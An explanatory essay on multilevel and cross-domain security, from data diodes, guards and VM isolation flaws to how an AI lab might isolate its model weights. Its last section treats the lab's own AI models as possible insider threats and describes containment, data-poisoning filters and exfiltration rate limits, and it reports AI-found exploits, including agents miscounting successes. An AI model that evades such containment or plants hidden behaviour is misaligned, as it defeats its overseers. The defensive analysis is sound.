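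Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School tried showing one level at a time in *MYSEA* (Irvine, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009), which connects ordinary diskless PCs to a multilevel server that stores everyone's files. A small trusted device between each PC and the network handles the login and lets the user choose a level. As in periods processing, she has to switch the PC off and on again to clear its memory before she moves to a less sensitive session, but she doesn't have to swap disks. Unlike with separate networks, she can also read down, opening an Unclassified file from a Secret session without anyone having copied it.

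### Starlight: a low window on a high screen

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation developed Starlight to let people read down between separate networks. The company Tenix sold it as the Interactive Link. The user works at a computer on the high network, but her keyboard and mouse plug into a trusted switch instead of the computer.

The switch sends the user's keystrokes to the high computer when set to high, and past that computer to a server on the low network when set to low. The server's screen images travel through a one-way link into the high network and appear in a window on the user's screen. The high computer has no path to the low network, so a hostile program on it can read everything in the low window but cannot send data down, which only the person at the keyboard can do.

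A thin client relies on the software in its connecting server to stop data from flowing to lower levels, whereas Starlight relies on hardware. Starlight has a narrower use, since it only shows low data to high users. Irvine and colleagues also point out that Starlight doesn't remove the cost of maintaining separate networks.

The pictures that Starlight sends to the higher level are data crossing between levels, so Starlight needs a one-way link, one of the main tools of transfer systems.

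### One-way links

Many organizations still move data on disks. Under Department of Defense policy, only designated staff may do this, and they must mark and account for every disk. The official responsible for the organization's systems approves these transfers. Any substitute the official appoints must be at least a colonel, Navy captain or civilian equivalent. *Cross Domain Solutions & Multi Level Security*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), identifies external storage media as something that slows AFRL's research.

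A data diode replaces the disk with a link that carries data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so changing the software at either end cannot reverse the flow.

Because nothing can travel back, the receiver cannot report a missing packet. Suppose a file takes 10,000 packets and the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random. The chance that the whole file arrives is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If the sender transmits every packet three times, the chance of losing all three copies of any one packet is one in a billion, and about one file in 100,000 arrives incomplete. This triples the traffic, so real systems often use more efficient error-correcting codes.

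Ordinary network connections need replies, so software on the sending side has to end the connection, extract the data and pass it over the diode. Software on the receiving side then starts a new connection. *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such products, describes this arrangement. As a side effect, malformed packets from the low network do not reach the high network in their original form.

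The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump also moves messages from low to high but handles the missing replies differently. It holds each message in a buffer and sends the low side its own acknowledgement. The high side could still signal to the low side by reading messages slowly, which would fill the buffer and delay the acknowledgements, so the Pump partly randomizes when it sends them.

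A diode restricts which way data moves but doesn't check what the data contains. A diode that only lets data into the high network prevents leaks but also lets viruses in. These viruses can damage the high network, though they cannot use the diode to send out what they find. A diode that only lets data out of the high network does not stop secrets from leaking.

### Guards

Agencies use a guard to check content passing between two networks. The guard traditionally runs on its own computer, which is the only physical link between the networks. Payne, Sonnek and Harp (2012) explain in *XEBHRA* that this placement ensures nothing can bypass the guard.

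Guards work best on data with a fixed format. For example, if a Secret system sends ship positions to an Unclassified one, the guard can require each message to contain only a latitude between −90 and 90, a longitude between −180 and 180, and a time. This prevents a hostile program on the Secret network from attaching a document.

But it can still hide data in fields that the guard allows. If it controls the last digit of the latitude and of the longitude, each message can carry any of 100 values, or about 6.6 bits. At one message a minute, that adds up to about 1.2 kilobytes a day. The guard can reduce the leak by rounding the positions, which also makes them less useful.

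A word-processor file is much harder to check because it can contain images, macros, deleted text and other files. NSA writes guidance on how to inspect and clean files in the formats the department uses.

Guards are also expensive. Payne and colleagues report that certifying the software can cost almost six figures, and that data centers may charge more for custom guard hardware because they cannot easily reuse it. By 2008 the government office that coordinated cross-domain systems had proposed offering guards as a central service over the network. Payne and colleagues object that troops in the field often lose their network connection and need guards that work without it.

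Payne and colleagues put the guard in a VM between a high VM and a low VM on one computer. For n networks, one computer then replaces n + 1 computers. A small separate VM provides each connection to the guard, so that Xen's control domain does not have to handle traffic from both levels. Their prototype passed data between VMs at about the speed of gigabit Ethernet, and a certified guard ran on it unchanged. But the guard's certification assumed separate hardware and networks. The prototype also used ordinary Xen, which they considered too complex to analyze convincingly for this purpose. They proposed moving to a more trustworthy hypervisor and named XenClient XT, the basis of SecureView, as a candidate.

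### Human review

A person must review some data before it moves to a lower security level. The Department of Defense calls this "reliable human review" and requires it where a transfer system is not good enough to approve the data automatically. The reviewer must know the subject and check that the data meets the security rules for its new level. The policy also calls for training and an audit trail back to the person who originated the data.

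A person can recognize that a harmless-looking sentence gives away a source, which a guard usually cannot do. But a person reading a document on screen does not see its deleted text or data hidden in its images, so the policy also provides for cleaning tools.

Review is also slow. At three minutes a document, one reviewer can check 160 in an eight-hour day. That may be enough for an office that releases reports, but not for a continuous stream of sensor readings.

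### The Regrade Server

VMware let users copy and paste between VMs through a clipboard, but NSA judged its safeguards too weak. For NetTop, NSA developed a replacement called the Regrader, which combined a user's decision with automatic checks and sent the data through a central Regrade Server.

Suppose an analyst wants to move a paragraph from her Secret VM to her Unclassified one. In outline, the exchange works like this:

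1. She selects the paragraph, and the Secret VM sends it to the server with a request to move it.
2. The server sends back a challenge, such as a random number that it has not used before.
3. Her token, a small trusted device, computes the response from the challenge and a secret key. Windows does not have the key and cannot compute the response itself.
4. The server checks the response and looks up whether its policy lets this user move data from Secret to Unclassified.
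5. It "sanitizes" the paragraph to make it harder to carry hidden or malicious content across.
6. It records the transfer in a log, which security staff can monitor for suspicious activity.
7. It delivers the cleaned paragraph to the Unclassified VM.

The token is necessary because NetTop's designers assumed that an attacker might control Windows. Without it, a hostile program could request transfers in the analyst's name while she was away.

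The token shows that the analyst approved a transfer, but not necessarily that she approved this paragraph. A hostile program could display one paragraph and send the server another. To prevent this, the token's response has to depend on the text, and the analyst has to see that text on a display that Windows does not control.

With a central server, every user's transfers go through the same rules and the same log. But an attacker who took over the server could move anything that any user was allowed to move. The first version of NetTop that NSA approved did not let users transfer data at all, so it had neither the benefit nor the risk.

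### Why moving data down is harder

Data moved to a higher level can bring in malicious software. An agency can defend against this without understanding the data, by converting a document to a simpler format or by opening it in a quarantine VM, as analysts did with BoxTop. If a virus still gets in, a high network with no route out limits what the attacker gains.

Moving data to a lower level can reveal a secret, and the agency usually cannot make it secret again. Whether a document reveals a secret depends on what its readers already know. In Karger's example, a spy learns that the enemy will attack at dawn. A guard can block any message that contains the spy's name, but if only a few enemy officers knew the time of the attack, a warning that passes a check for forbidden words still helps the enemy find the spy.

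Images pose the same problem. A satellite photograph of a public harbor may show nothing secret, but its sharpness reveals how good the camera is.

A program can also hide data in an image. Replacing the lowest bit of each pixel's three color values in a one-megapixel photograph stores 375 kilobytes, or roughly 60,000 words of plain text, without visibly changing the picture. A guard can destroy the hidden data by randomizing the lowest bits, but it cannot remove what the photograph shows without making the photograph useless.

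Automation has therefore gone further in the upward direction. AFRL's planned deliverables include automated movement from low to high, but not the reverse. Cloud services now offer transfer in both directions. In January 2025, the Army's chief information officer issued a policy on using cross-domain transfer as a cloud service in either direction, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes an approved Amazon system for software developers at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network infrastructure. Previously, people often burned CDs by hand to move data.

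### Who approves these systems

In the United States, a product's approval does not by itself allow an office to use it. Suppose an office on the Secret network wants to send daily supply reports to an Unclassified one. Under the Department of Defense policy, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The office takes its request to its own service's cross-domain support staff, who look for a shared service that already does the job.
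2. If no shared service fits, they consider another guard already in operation or a product on the government's baseline list. Products reach the list after laboratory tests of their functions and security.
3. The official responsible for the office's system authorizes the guard to operate there. This step is accreditation.
4. A department-wide risk committee, or a working group acting for it, decides whether to allow this particular flow of information.
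5. The office has to have the authorization revalidated every year. Inspectors visit in the first year and then every three years.

The department makes the fourth decision centrally because a local connection can affect other networks. Suppose one site has a guard that passes data from Top Secret to Secret, and another has a guard that passes data from Secret to Unclassified. Each guard may be acceptable for its own pair of levels, but if both sites share the Secret network, data can move from Top Secret to Unclassified through the two guards, even if nobody has assessed that route. The department calls a series of connections like this "chaining".

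Top Secret intelligence networks also follow the rules of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Defense Intelligence Agency authorizes shared services on JWICS. Staff who find a guard running without approval must immediately notify the chain of command, which decides whether to disconnect it. Older products move to a "sunset" list, and their users must replace them by an agreed date.

These rules are still in force. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still included the 2015 policy in September 2026. The only change to the policy since 2015 was an administrative one in August 2017, so it still refers to the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office. That office's role has passed to the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office at NSA. A January 2022 White House memorandum confirmed the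 NSA office's authority over systems that handle classified information across the government.

### What "Raise the Bar" changed

The larger changes since 2015 have come from this NSA office's Raise the Bar program. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the program covers every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information or that companies sell for export. Mercury's *Cross-Domain Solutions* dates the initiative to 2016, and Green Hills Software dates the first published standards to 2018. NSA issued another version of its design requirements in July 2022.

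The NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, the government's internal network, so most public descriptions come from vendors. One vendor, Owl Cyber Defense, lists three design rules for cross-domain solutions: data must cross on one-way links, nothing can bypass the security checks, and developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently.

Independence between checks matters because one programming error can defeat several of them. If two filters each miss 1% of bad files, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.01% get past both. If both use the same code to read a file, a bug in that code can let the same bad file past both.

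Green Hills Software reports that the 2022 White House memorandum also required any agency with a cross-domain solution connected to a national security system to describe its progress towards Raise the Bar and any lack of money that prevented compliance.

Products now take longer to reach the baseline list. AFRL reports that its own transfer system, X-ARBITOR, went through months of laboratory assessment before NSA's office listed it. The system can now serve both sites that connect Top Secret networks to lower ones and sites that work only at Secret and below.

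Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* supports the stricter rules but predicts that they will affect cost, performance and operating procedures, and drive some vendors out of the market. Owl sells one-way hardware that fits the new rules and would benefit from less competition, but its prediction about cost is plausible, since independent filters mean more software to write and test.

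## How strong is the separation between virtual machines?

Unlike two computers on separate networks, two virtual machines (VMs) on one computer share a processor, memory and software, so an attacker who controls the less sensitive VM can attack the other without crossing a network. Researchers keep finding flaws, some more than fifteen years old, in widely used hypervisors, and attackers have probably used at least three of these flaws.

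### What a shared computer adds

Suppose an attacker has taken over Windows in the Unclassified VM of an analyst's workstation. He can try to reach her Secret data in several ways that would not work, or would work less well, against a separate Secret PC:

- exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the host or control domain that serves the VMs
- infer data from the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that all the VMs use
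- alter the firmware of the computer or one of its parts, if the hypervisor lets his VM reach it
- leave data or hostile code on a device, such as a USB drive, that the computer later hands to the Secret VM
- wait for her to type Secret text into the Unclassified window

An I/O memory management unit limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, but it does not clean the device when the computer reassigns it to another VM. Karger adds that some drivers must still be trusted even with this unit. If several VMs share a disk or a network card, its driver has to keep their data apart.

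The last two risks also exist with separate PCs. An analyst who uses one keyboard for several PCs can type into the wrong one, and the keyboard switch is a shared device.

### What Karger required of a multilevel hypervisor

In his 2005 report for IBM, Karger argued that, in addition to isolation, users at a high security level need to be able to read lower-level data without copying it and to release selected information to a lower level.

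A one-way network can let a Secret VM read data from an Unclassified one. The Secret VM must not send acknowledgements back, so a trusted intermediary has to accept every packet and store it until the Secret VM is ready. If the Unclassified VM sends 10 megabits a second and the Secret VM accepts nothing for eight hours, the intermediary has to hold 36 GB. Karger wanted a different intermediary for each pair of levels, to limit what any one of them could expose. This requires n(n − 1)/2 intermediaries for n levels, or 15 for six.

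He preferred the common file store of a sharing hypervisor, run by the hypervisor itself or by a highly trusted VM. Corrections to a low file in this store appear at every level at once. The store can be fairly simple because most of its files would be virtual disks that rarely change size.

The store also helps with releasing information:

1. The analyst puts the file she wants to release into the store.
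2. The store prevents any untrusted program from changing the file while people or trusted programs review it, which can take hours.
3. After the last approval, the store changes the file's level in a single step that either finishes completely or does not happen.

Without the second step, a hostile program could replace the text after the reviewer had approved it.

Karger's best examples of such sharing hypervisors were KVM/370, from the 1970s, and a virtual machine monitor from Digital that aimed at A1, the top Orange Book rating. (KVM/370 is unrelated to KVM, the modern hypervisor in Linux.) NetTop and IBM's PR/SM, by contrast, only isolated their VMs. PR/SM has limited sharing features, but a customer who turns them on is no longer running the version that evaluators approved.

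Sharing makes the hypervisor more complicated. Karger thought the file store would run faster inside the hypervisor than in a separate VM, which would need extra switches between VMs for every disk operation. But code inside the hypervisor has full control of the computer, so he wanted the store in its own layers within the hypervisor. He warned that his performance argument was theoretical, since the first attempts by Digital's engineers to speed up their hypervisor did little.

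| Karger's requirement | NetTop | SecureView |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate VMs at different levels | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |
| Let a high VM read low files without a copy | No | No, though the user can see both windows |
| Hold, review and release a file to a lower level | Not in the first approved version | No, this needs a separate transfer system |
| Keep drivers out of the trusted code | No, they run in the Linux host | Partly, network drivers have their own VM |
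| Reach EAL6 before serving users with different clearances | No, its host reached EAL4+ | No, evaluators used NIST's security controls |

Both systems were therefore pure isolation designs in Karger's sense, and their security depends on how well they isolate their virtual machines. NSA's two evaluations found no way to break that isolation in NetTop, but the public record on similar hypervisors covers many more years and attackers.

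### Flaws in the hypervisor itself

In March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, disclosed three flaws that attackers appeared to have used already. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) describes their effects:

- The most serious, rated 9.3 out of 10, let someone with administrator rights in a VM run code in the host process that serves that VM.
- The second, rated 8.2, let code in that process write to the host's kernel and so escape the process's restrictions.
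- The third, rated 7.1, leaked memory from the same process.

Customers had no workaround, so they had to install new versions. The second flaw affected ESXi, VMware's type 1 hypervisor for servers. The other two also affected VMware Workstation, the product line NetTop used.

On a workstation built like NetTop, an attacker who exploited the first flaw would have controlled one VMware process on the Linux host, with only the permissions that the SELinux policy gave that process. To reach the Secret VM, the attacker would have needed another flaw, in the policy or the kernel. NetTop's ban on network connections to the host would not have helped, because this attack starts inside a VM.

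A flaw in KVM's memory management, present since 2010, was disclosed in July 2026. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports a published demonstration in which a VM crashes its host, and claims by others of a full takeover. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* said there were no known attacks. The fix must be installed in the host's kernel, so someone who only rents a VM cannot apply it.

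Januscape affects only computers that let a VM run other VMs inside it, a feature called nested virtualization. According to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, most installations never run the faulty code, which may be why few people had reviewed it. Administrators who could not patch at once could turn the feature off. A workstation with a fixed purpose can omit many such features from the start.

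In October 2015 the developers of Xen, the hypervisor in SecureView, disclosed a flaw that let the administrator of a VM take control of the whole computer. The flaw had been present for at least six years. It affected VMs whose operating system had been adapted for Xen, but not those running unmodified Windows.

These cases are a small share of all reported flaws. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed 481 Linux kernel flaws from the first weeks of July and judged that, in general, none needed an emergency patch. But a few were urgent for particular users. One let a VM take over its host on computers using SEV-SNP, an AMD feature meant to protect VMs from the host.

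### Flaws in the software around it

A flaw in the system beneath a hypervisor can let an attacker break out of a VM even when the hypervisor is sound. In October 2026 researchers disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that handles network packets from VMs. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* explains that the flaw was in neither KVM nor Firecracker, the small Amazon program that the researchers used to run their VM. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, traces the flaw to a version of Linux from 2008.

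The researchers found the vulnerability during a contest in which the cloud company Vercel offered prizes of up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total for breaking out of its VMs. They showed on Vercel's production computers that a VM could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each packet, or about 32 kilobytes a second at a thousand packets a second.

They achieved a full takeover only on their own laboratory machines, where they ran Firecracker with full privileges and without the "jailer", a program that normally restricts it. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports no publicly confirmed malicious use. Administrators have to patch the host and restart it, which also stops every VM on it. Amazon said its own cloud services were not affected.

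The effect of such a flaw on a workstation would depend on which system handles the packets. NetTop's virtual hubs were part of a VMware driver in the host's kernel, where a similar flaw could have exposed data at every level. In SecureView, a separate network VM does much of the packet handling, which would limit the damage.

### Leaks through the processor

Some attacks do not need a flaw in any program. A covert channel needs a hostile program on the high side to send signals, but a side channel does not, because the attacker infers the data from traces that normal activity leaves in shared hardware.

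In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that exploit how processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. The processor discards the results of unneeded instructions, but traces remain in the cache. In August 2018 Intel disclosed a related problem, L1 Terminal Fault, which could let a VM read data that another VM or the hypervisor had left in the cache of the same processor core.

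Hypervisor developers responded by clearing that cache before starting a VM. This was not enough on processors that run two programs on one core at once, since the second program could refill the cache. Administrators had to turn that feature off or make sure that VMs with different trust levels never shared a core. Both measures reduce performance. Later processors have built-in fixes for the known attacks, but researchers have continued to find new variants.

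A workstation is attractive to a patient attacker because its Secret and Unclassified VMs run side by side for hours. But side channels usually reveal data slowly, and the attacker has to pick out what he wants from everything else that passes through the processor. A 32-byte encryption key is therefore a more practical target than a large collection of documents.

Processors can also have errors. OSV's *OESA-2026-2869*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, lists more than a dozen Arm processor designs that may let a program write to a more privileged level's resources. Operating system updates can sometimes work around such errors. Separate computers may use the same faulty processor design, but a program on one cannot use the fault to read the other's memory.

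### Finding flaws with AI

AI has made old flaws cheaper to find. The team that found PwnEscape spent less than $700 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over three days. According to Clubic, people directed the investigation, checked the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results.

OpenAI then tested an unreleased model on the whole kernel, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports. The model's agents first chose the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. In 12 hours they found 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. They ended up with working attacks on 948 distinct flaws, each giving an ordinary user full control of the system. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw.

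An attacker who uses one of these kernel flaws inside the Secret VM gains control of that VM but does not escape from it. NetTop's designers already assumed that an attacker could control a VM. The flaws matter more on the host. If the first VMware flaw of 2025 gave an attacker a process on a NetTop's Linux host, a kernel flaw could take him past the SELinux policy. OpenAI tested an ordinary desktop version of Linux, so NetTop's stripped-down host would probably have exposed fewer of the flaws.

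The count also depends on careful checking. In an early run the agents reported 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI added an independent check and wrote a patch for each flaw. By the end of the ten-day project, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux.

Other developers report similar abilities. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and built attacks that gain full control of Linux.

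Defenders can use the same tools, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders find and fix it. But agencies often cannot install a fix on a classified system at once. If accreditors approved a particular version, the agency has to choose between running that version with a published flaw and running a fixed version that nobody has approved. Agencies face this choice more often when flaws are easier to find.

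### A smaller target and a larger loss

The argument for VMs is strongest when the alternative is an ordinary operating system. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and every program on a Linux computer can request hundreds of services from it. A VM has access only to a processor, some memory and a few imitation devices. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published since the start of 2026. Researchers it quotes therefore advise against relying on containers, which separate programs but let them share one kernel, and recommend small VMs instead. Vercel follows this advice, assuming that its customers' code is hostile and relying on the VM to contain it.

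A multilevel operating system relies on its kernel to keep security levels apart, so a small hypervisor is arguably easier to defend. This advantage shrinks when the hypervisor runs on a full operating system. Karger thought that Linux was so complex that it would probably never reach high assurance without major rewriting, and that SELinux made it more complex still. PwnEscape supports his concern because it got past a small VM program through the large kernel underneath.

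The argument against VMs is about how much is lost when the barrier fails. Suppose an agency has 500 shared workstations, and an attacker has a 10% chance each year of taking over the Unclassified VM on each one. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that he has a usable flaw in the hypervisor. On average, he reaches the higher levels on 500 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1 workstation a year.

All 500 workstations run the same hypervisor, so an attacker would reach none of them in 98 years out of 100 and could reach about 50 at once in the other two. An agency cannot conclude from ten years without a breach that the risk is small, because at these odds it would see ten such years about 82% of the time.

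### What separate computers leave unsolved

Physical separation removes the shared processor, memory and hypervisor, so none of the flaws above would let an attacker move from one network to another. People still need to move data between the networks, however, and every disk they carry across could carry a virus.

William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, described such a case in 2010. In 2008, someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The malware spread through both unclassified and classified systems at Central Command, which had adopted NetTop a few years earlier. The networks had no direct electronic connection, but people carried storage devices between them.

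Insiders can leak data under either design. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks. She had the required clearance and used ordinary storage media, so a shared workstation would not have stopped her any more than the separate one did.

| Threat | Separate computers | VMs on one computer |
|---|---|---|
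| Flaw in the hypervisor or host | Does not apply | Can expose every level |
| Processor side channel | Cannot cross between levels | Can cross until fixed or blocked |
| Altered firmware | Affects one level at a time | Can affect every level |
| Infected removable disk | Can cross when someone carries it | The same, unless the software blocks the disk |
| Typing at the wrong level | Possible, especially with a shared keyboard | Possible, and colored borders help |
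| Dishonest user | Can copy whatever she can read | The same, and she can also attack the hypervisor |

VMs can have an advantage in the fourth row because a central policy can forbid every Windows VM from using USB drives, and a hostile program inside Windows cannot change that policy. On separate PCs, the rule usually depends on Windows itself or on physically blocking the ports. A convenient workstation may also reduce the temptation to carry disks, but only if it has an approved way to transfer files.

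The choice therefore depends on which attacker matters most. Separate computers are clearly stronger against a capable outsider who has to reach the high network through software, but they add much less protection against someone who already has legitimate access to it.

### Why every user needed the highest clearance

A shared workstation has to withstand attacks from its own users and from people who can send data to one of its networks. The rule that every user must be cleared for the highest network largely addresses the threat from users.

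Suppose an analyst with only a Secret clearance used a NetTop connected to Secret and Top Secret networks, but did not have the password for the Top Secret VM. She could run attack programs from the Secret VM for months. She could also open the case, remove the disk or start the computer from another disk. Only the software would keep her from Top Secret data. If she had a Top Secret clearance, the same attack could still show her files she had no need to know, but none above her clearance.

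The old Orange Book practice reflected this difference in its ratings. In Karger's approximate modern equivalents, system high operation called for EAL4 or below and full multilevel operation for EAL6 or higher. B2, roughly EAL5, was for systems where every user had some clearance but not always the highest. One such system, which the Air Force ran in the Pentagon on Multics, an early secure operating system, held Top Secret data and admitted users with only Secret clearances.

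NetTop's host eventually reached EAL4+, which suits system high operation but not the other two modes. Because all the users were cleared, NSA could accept commercial software that it could not have accepted for users with mixed clearances. Meushaw and Simard add that NetTops were often in secure rooms where everyone had the highest clearance, so a passer-by posed no more risk than the user.

The rule does not protect against the second group, so the agency depends on the hypervisor and on limiting which networks the computer can reach, as NSA did when it first approved NetTop.

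The rule also reduces how many desks can share equipment. If 20 of an office's 100 staff work with Top Secret data, only those 20 can use workstations connected to a Top Secret network. The agency must either clear the other 80 for Top Secret, or give them separate computers and keep them out of the room when the workstations are unattended.

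## How would an AI lab separate the network that holds its weights?

An AI lab has to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, while most of its staff use the Internet all day. RAND (2024), a research organization, pointed out that a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can then run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

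RAND recommended an isolated network for labs that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and a draft standard from March 2026 describes one in detail. The layout resembles the separate networks of defense agencies. But most lab staff don't hold government clearances, and the lab also has to treat its own AI models as possible insider threats.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's levels, SL1 to SL5, measure how strong a lab's defenses are, whereas levels such as Secret measure how sensitive data is. SL1 stops amateurs at best. SL2 consists mainly of applying good industry practice everywhere, and it does not cover insiders. The next three levels call for increasing isolation:

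| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the lab keeps its weights | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders | On dedicated devices, which staff reach only through software that makes copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | In isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network | 8 |

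RAND recommended isolation because it did not think anyone could defend an Internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products. It made an exception for models in production, since customers have to reach them. It proposed protecting these models with new devices that would work like hardware security modules, which use encryption keys without revealing them. In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could reach SL5 yet, and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies.

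The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### Black Zones, the SL5 Network and Weight Enclaves

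*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level, SL5, into specific rules. Version 0.1 is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with members from AI labs, data center companies and government. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

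The draft divides a lab into three parts.

**Black Zones** are areas with no network path to protected data. Staff would read their e-mail and use the web there.

**The SL5 Network** has no connection to any outside network. Staff use it to develop, train and run the protected models, which the draft calls "covered models". All its equipment must be in Red Zones, which are rooms built to the intelligence agencies' rules for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken barrier, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. A Black Zone can be in the same building.

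Weight Enclaves are isolated subnetworks inside the SL5 Network. They contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training models, running them, and studying how they work internally.

The SL5 Network can cover several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data center. At least two inline encryptors from different suppliers protect each link between sites. But each Weight Enclave must fit within one site, and no direct network link may join two enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even several encryptors in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state.

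### Code and data on the way in

Suppose a researcher wants to use an open-source program and a large collection of web pages to train a protected model. Both come from outside, so the lab first places them in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems. Filters check them for attacks on AI models, such as web page text that plants hidden behavior in any model trained on it, or code comments that mislead an AI code reviewer.

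Material that passes the filters moves on to the SL5 Network. The lab quarantines the rest, and people review all of it or a sample. If the filters flag one page in 1,000 from a collection of 10 million pages, a full review covers 10,000 pages. At three minutes a page, that takes 500 hours, or more than 60 working days for one person.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best filters cannot stop sophisticated attackers. They want labs to record which version of a filter checked which data, so that a better filter can recheck the data later. They do not specify how approved data moves from the staging area to the SL5 Network. A data diode that only lets data into the network would suit this step.

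Researchers can run code on the SL5 Network that nobody has fully reviewed, and so can AI models that write and run their own experiments. This code has to stay in a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges, so the draft accepts a virtual machine as a barrier between an experiment and the rest of the network.

The rules are much stricter at the edge of a Weight Enclave. Code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it is installed there, and enclave machines run nothing else. This also applies to code on the accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation, including the small programs that perform single mathematical operations.

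Signing individual programs is not enough, because an attacker who controls the computer around the chip could run approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of weights to another part of memory, and another might send the contents of that memory to the computer. The draft suggests that the chip accept only approved sequences, or that the lab merge operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole.

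Encryption alone cannot protect the weights while a model runs because, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, the computation needs full access to the inputs and the weights. The draft would limit this access to the accelerator, which would decrypt the weights internally and prevent the surrounding computer from reading them. Keeping the weights secret would then no longer depend on the computer's operating system. Current chips fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a security feature of the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim to stop physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs would have to ask for them now.

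### A question and its answer

Suppose the researcher is in San Francisco and wants a protected model in a distant data center to check her plan for an experiment:

1. She enters a Red Zone through a mantrap, a space between two interlocking doors, and leaves her phone outside.
2. She types her question at a terminal on the SL5 Network.
3. Two encryptors encrypt the question before it leaves the building, and their counterparts at the data center decrypt it.
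4. The question enters the Weight Enclave through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests and returns results but gives her no other access to the machines inside.
5. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer.
6. Software in the enclave deletes the reasoning and sends out only the answer, through a link with a fixed maximum speed.
7. The answer returns to her terminal through the encryptors.

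The sixth step saves a lot of traffic. If the model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, only 5% of its output has to leave the enclave.

A Weight Enclave is closer to a network behind a very restrictive gateway than to an air-gapped one, because Thiergart and colleagues allow API access to it and the delivery of new code from the SL5 Network. They call the enclaves "air-gapped", but that term normally means that no network connects them to anything else. An attacker who controlled machines on both sides of the gateway could send weights through it, slowed only by its speed limit.

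The SL5 Network fits the term better because it has no outside connections. But its staff will eventually want to publish a paper or release a smaller model. The draft has detailed rules for data that enters the network and for data that leaves an enclave, but it doesn't describe how a lab would release a document from the SL5 Network to the outside. A lab would probably need guards and human reviewers, as defense agencies do.

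### How slow should the exit be?

The draft requires hardware to enforce the speed limit, because an attacker who took over a server could switch off a limit in software. It gives no figure. If the weights take up W bytes and the link carries C bits per second, copying them takes 8W/C seconds. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes. For one terabyte at one megabit per second:

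8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The same link has to carry the model's legitimate answers. If a token takes about five bytes of text, the trade-off looks like this:

| Speed limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Tokens per second for legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 25,000 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 250,000 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.5 million |
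| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 25 million |

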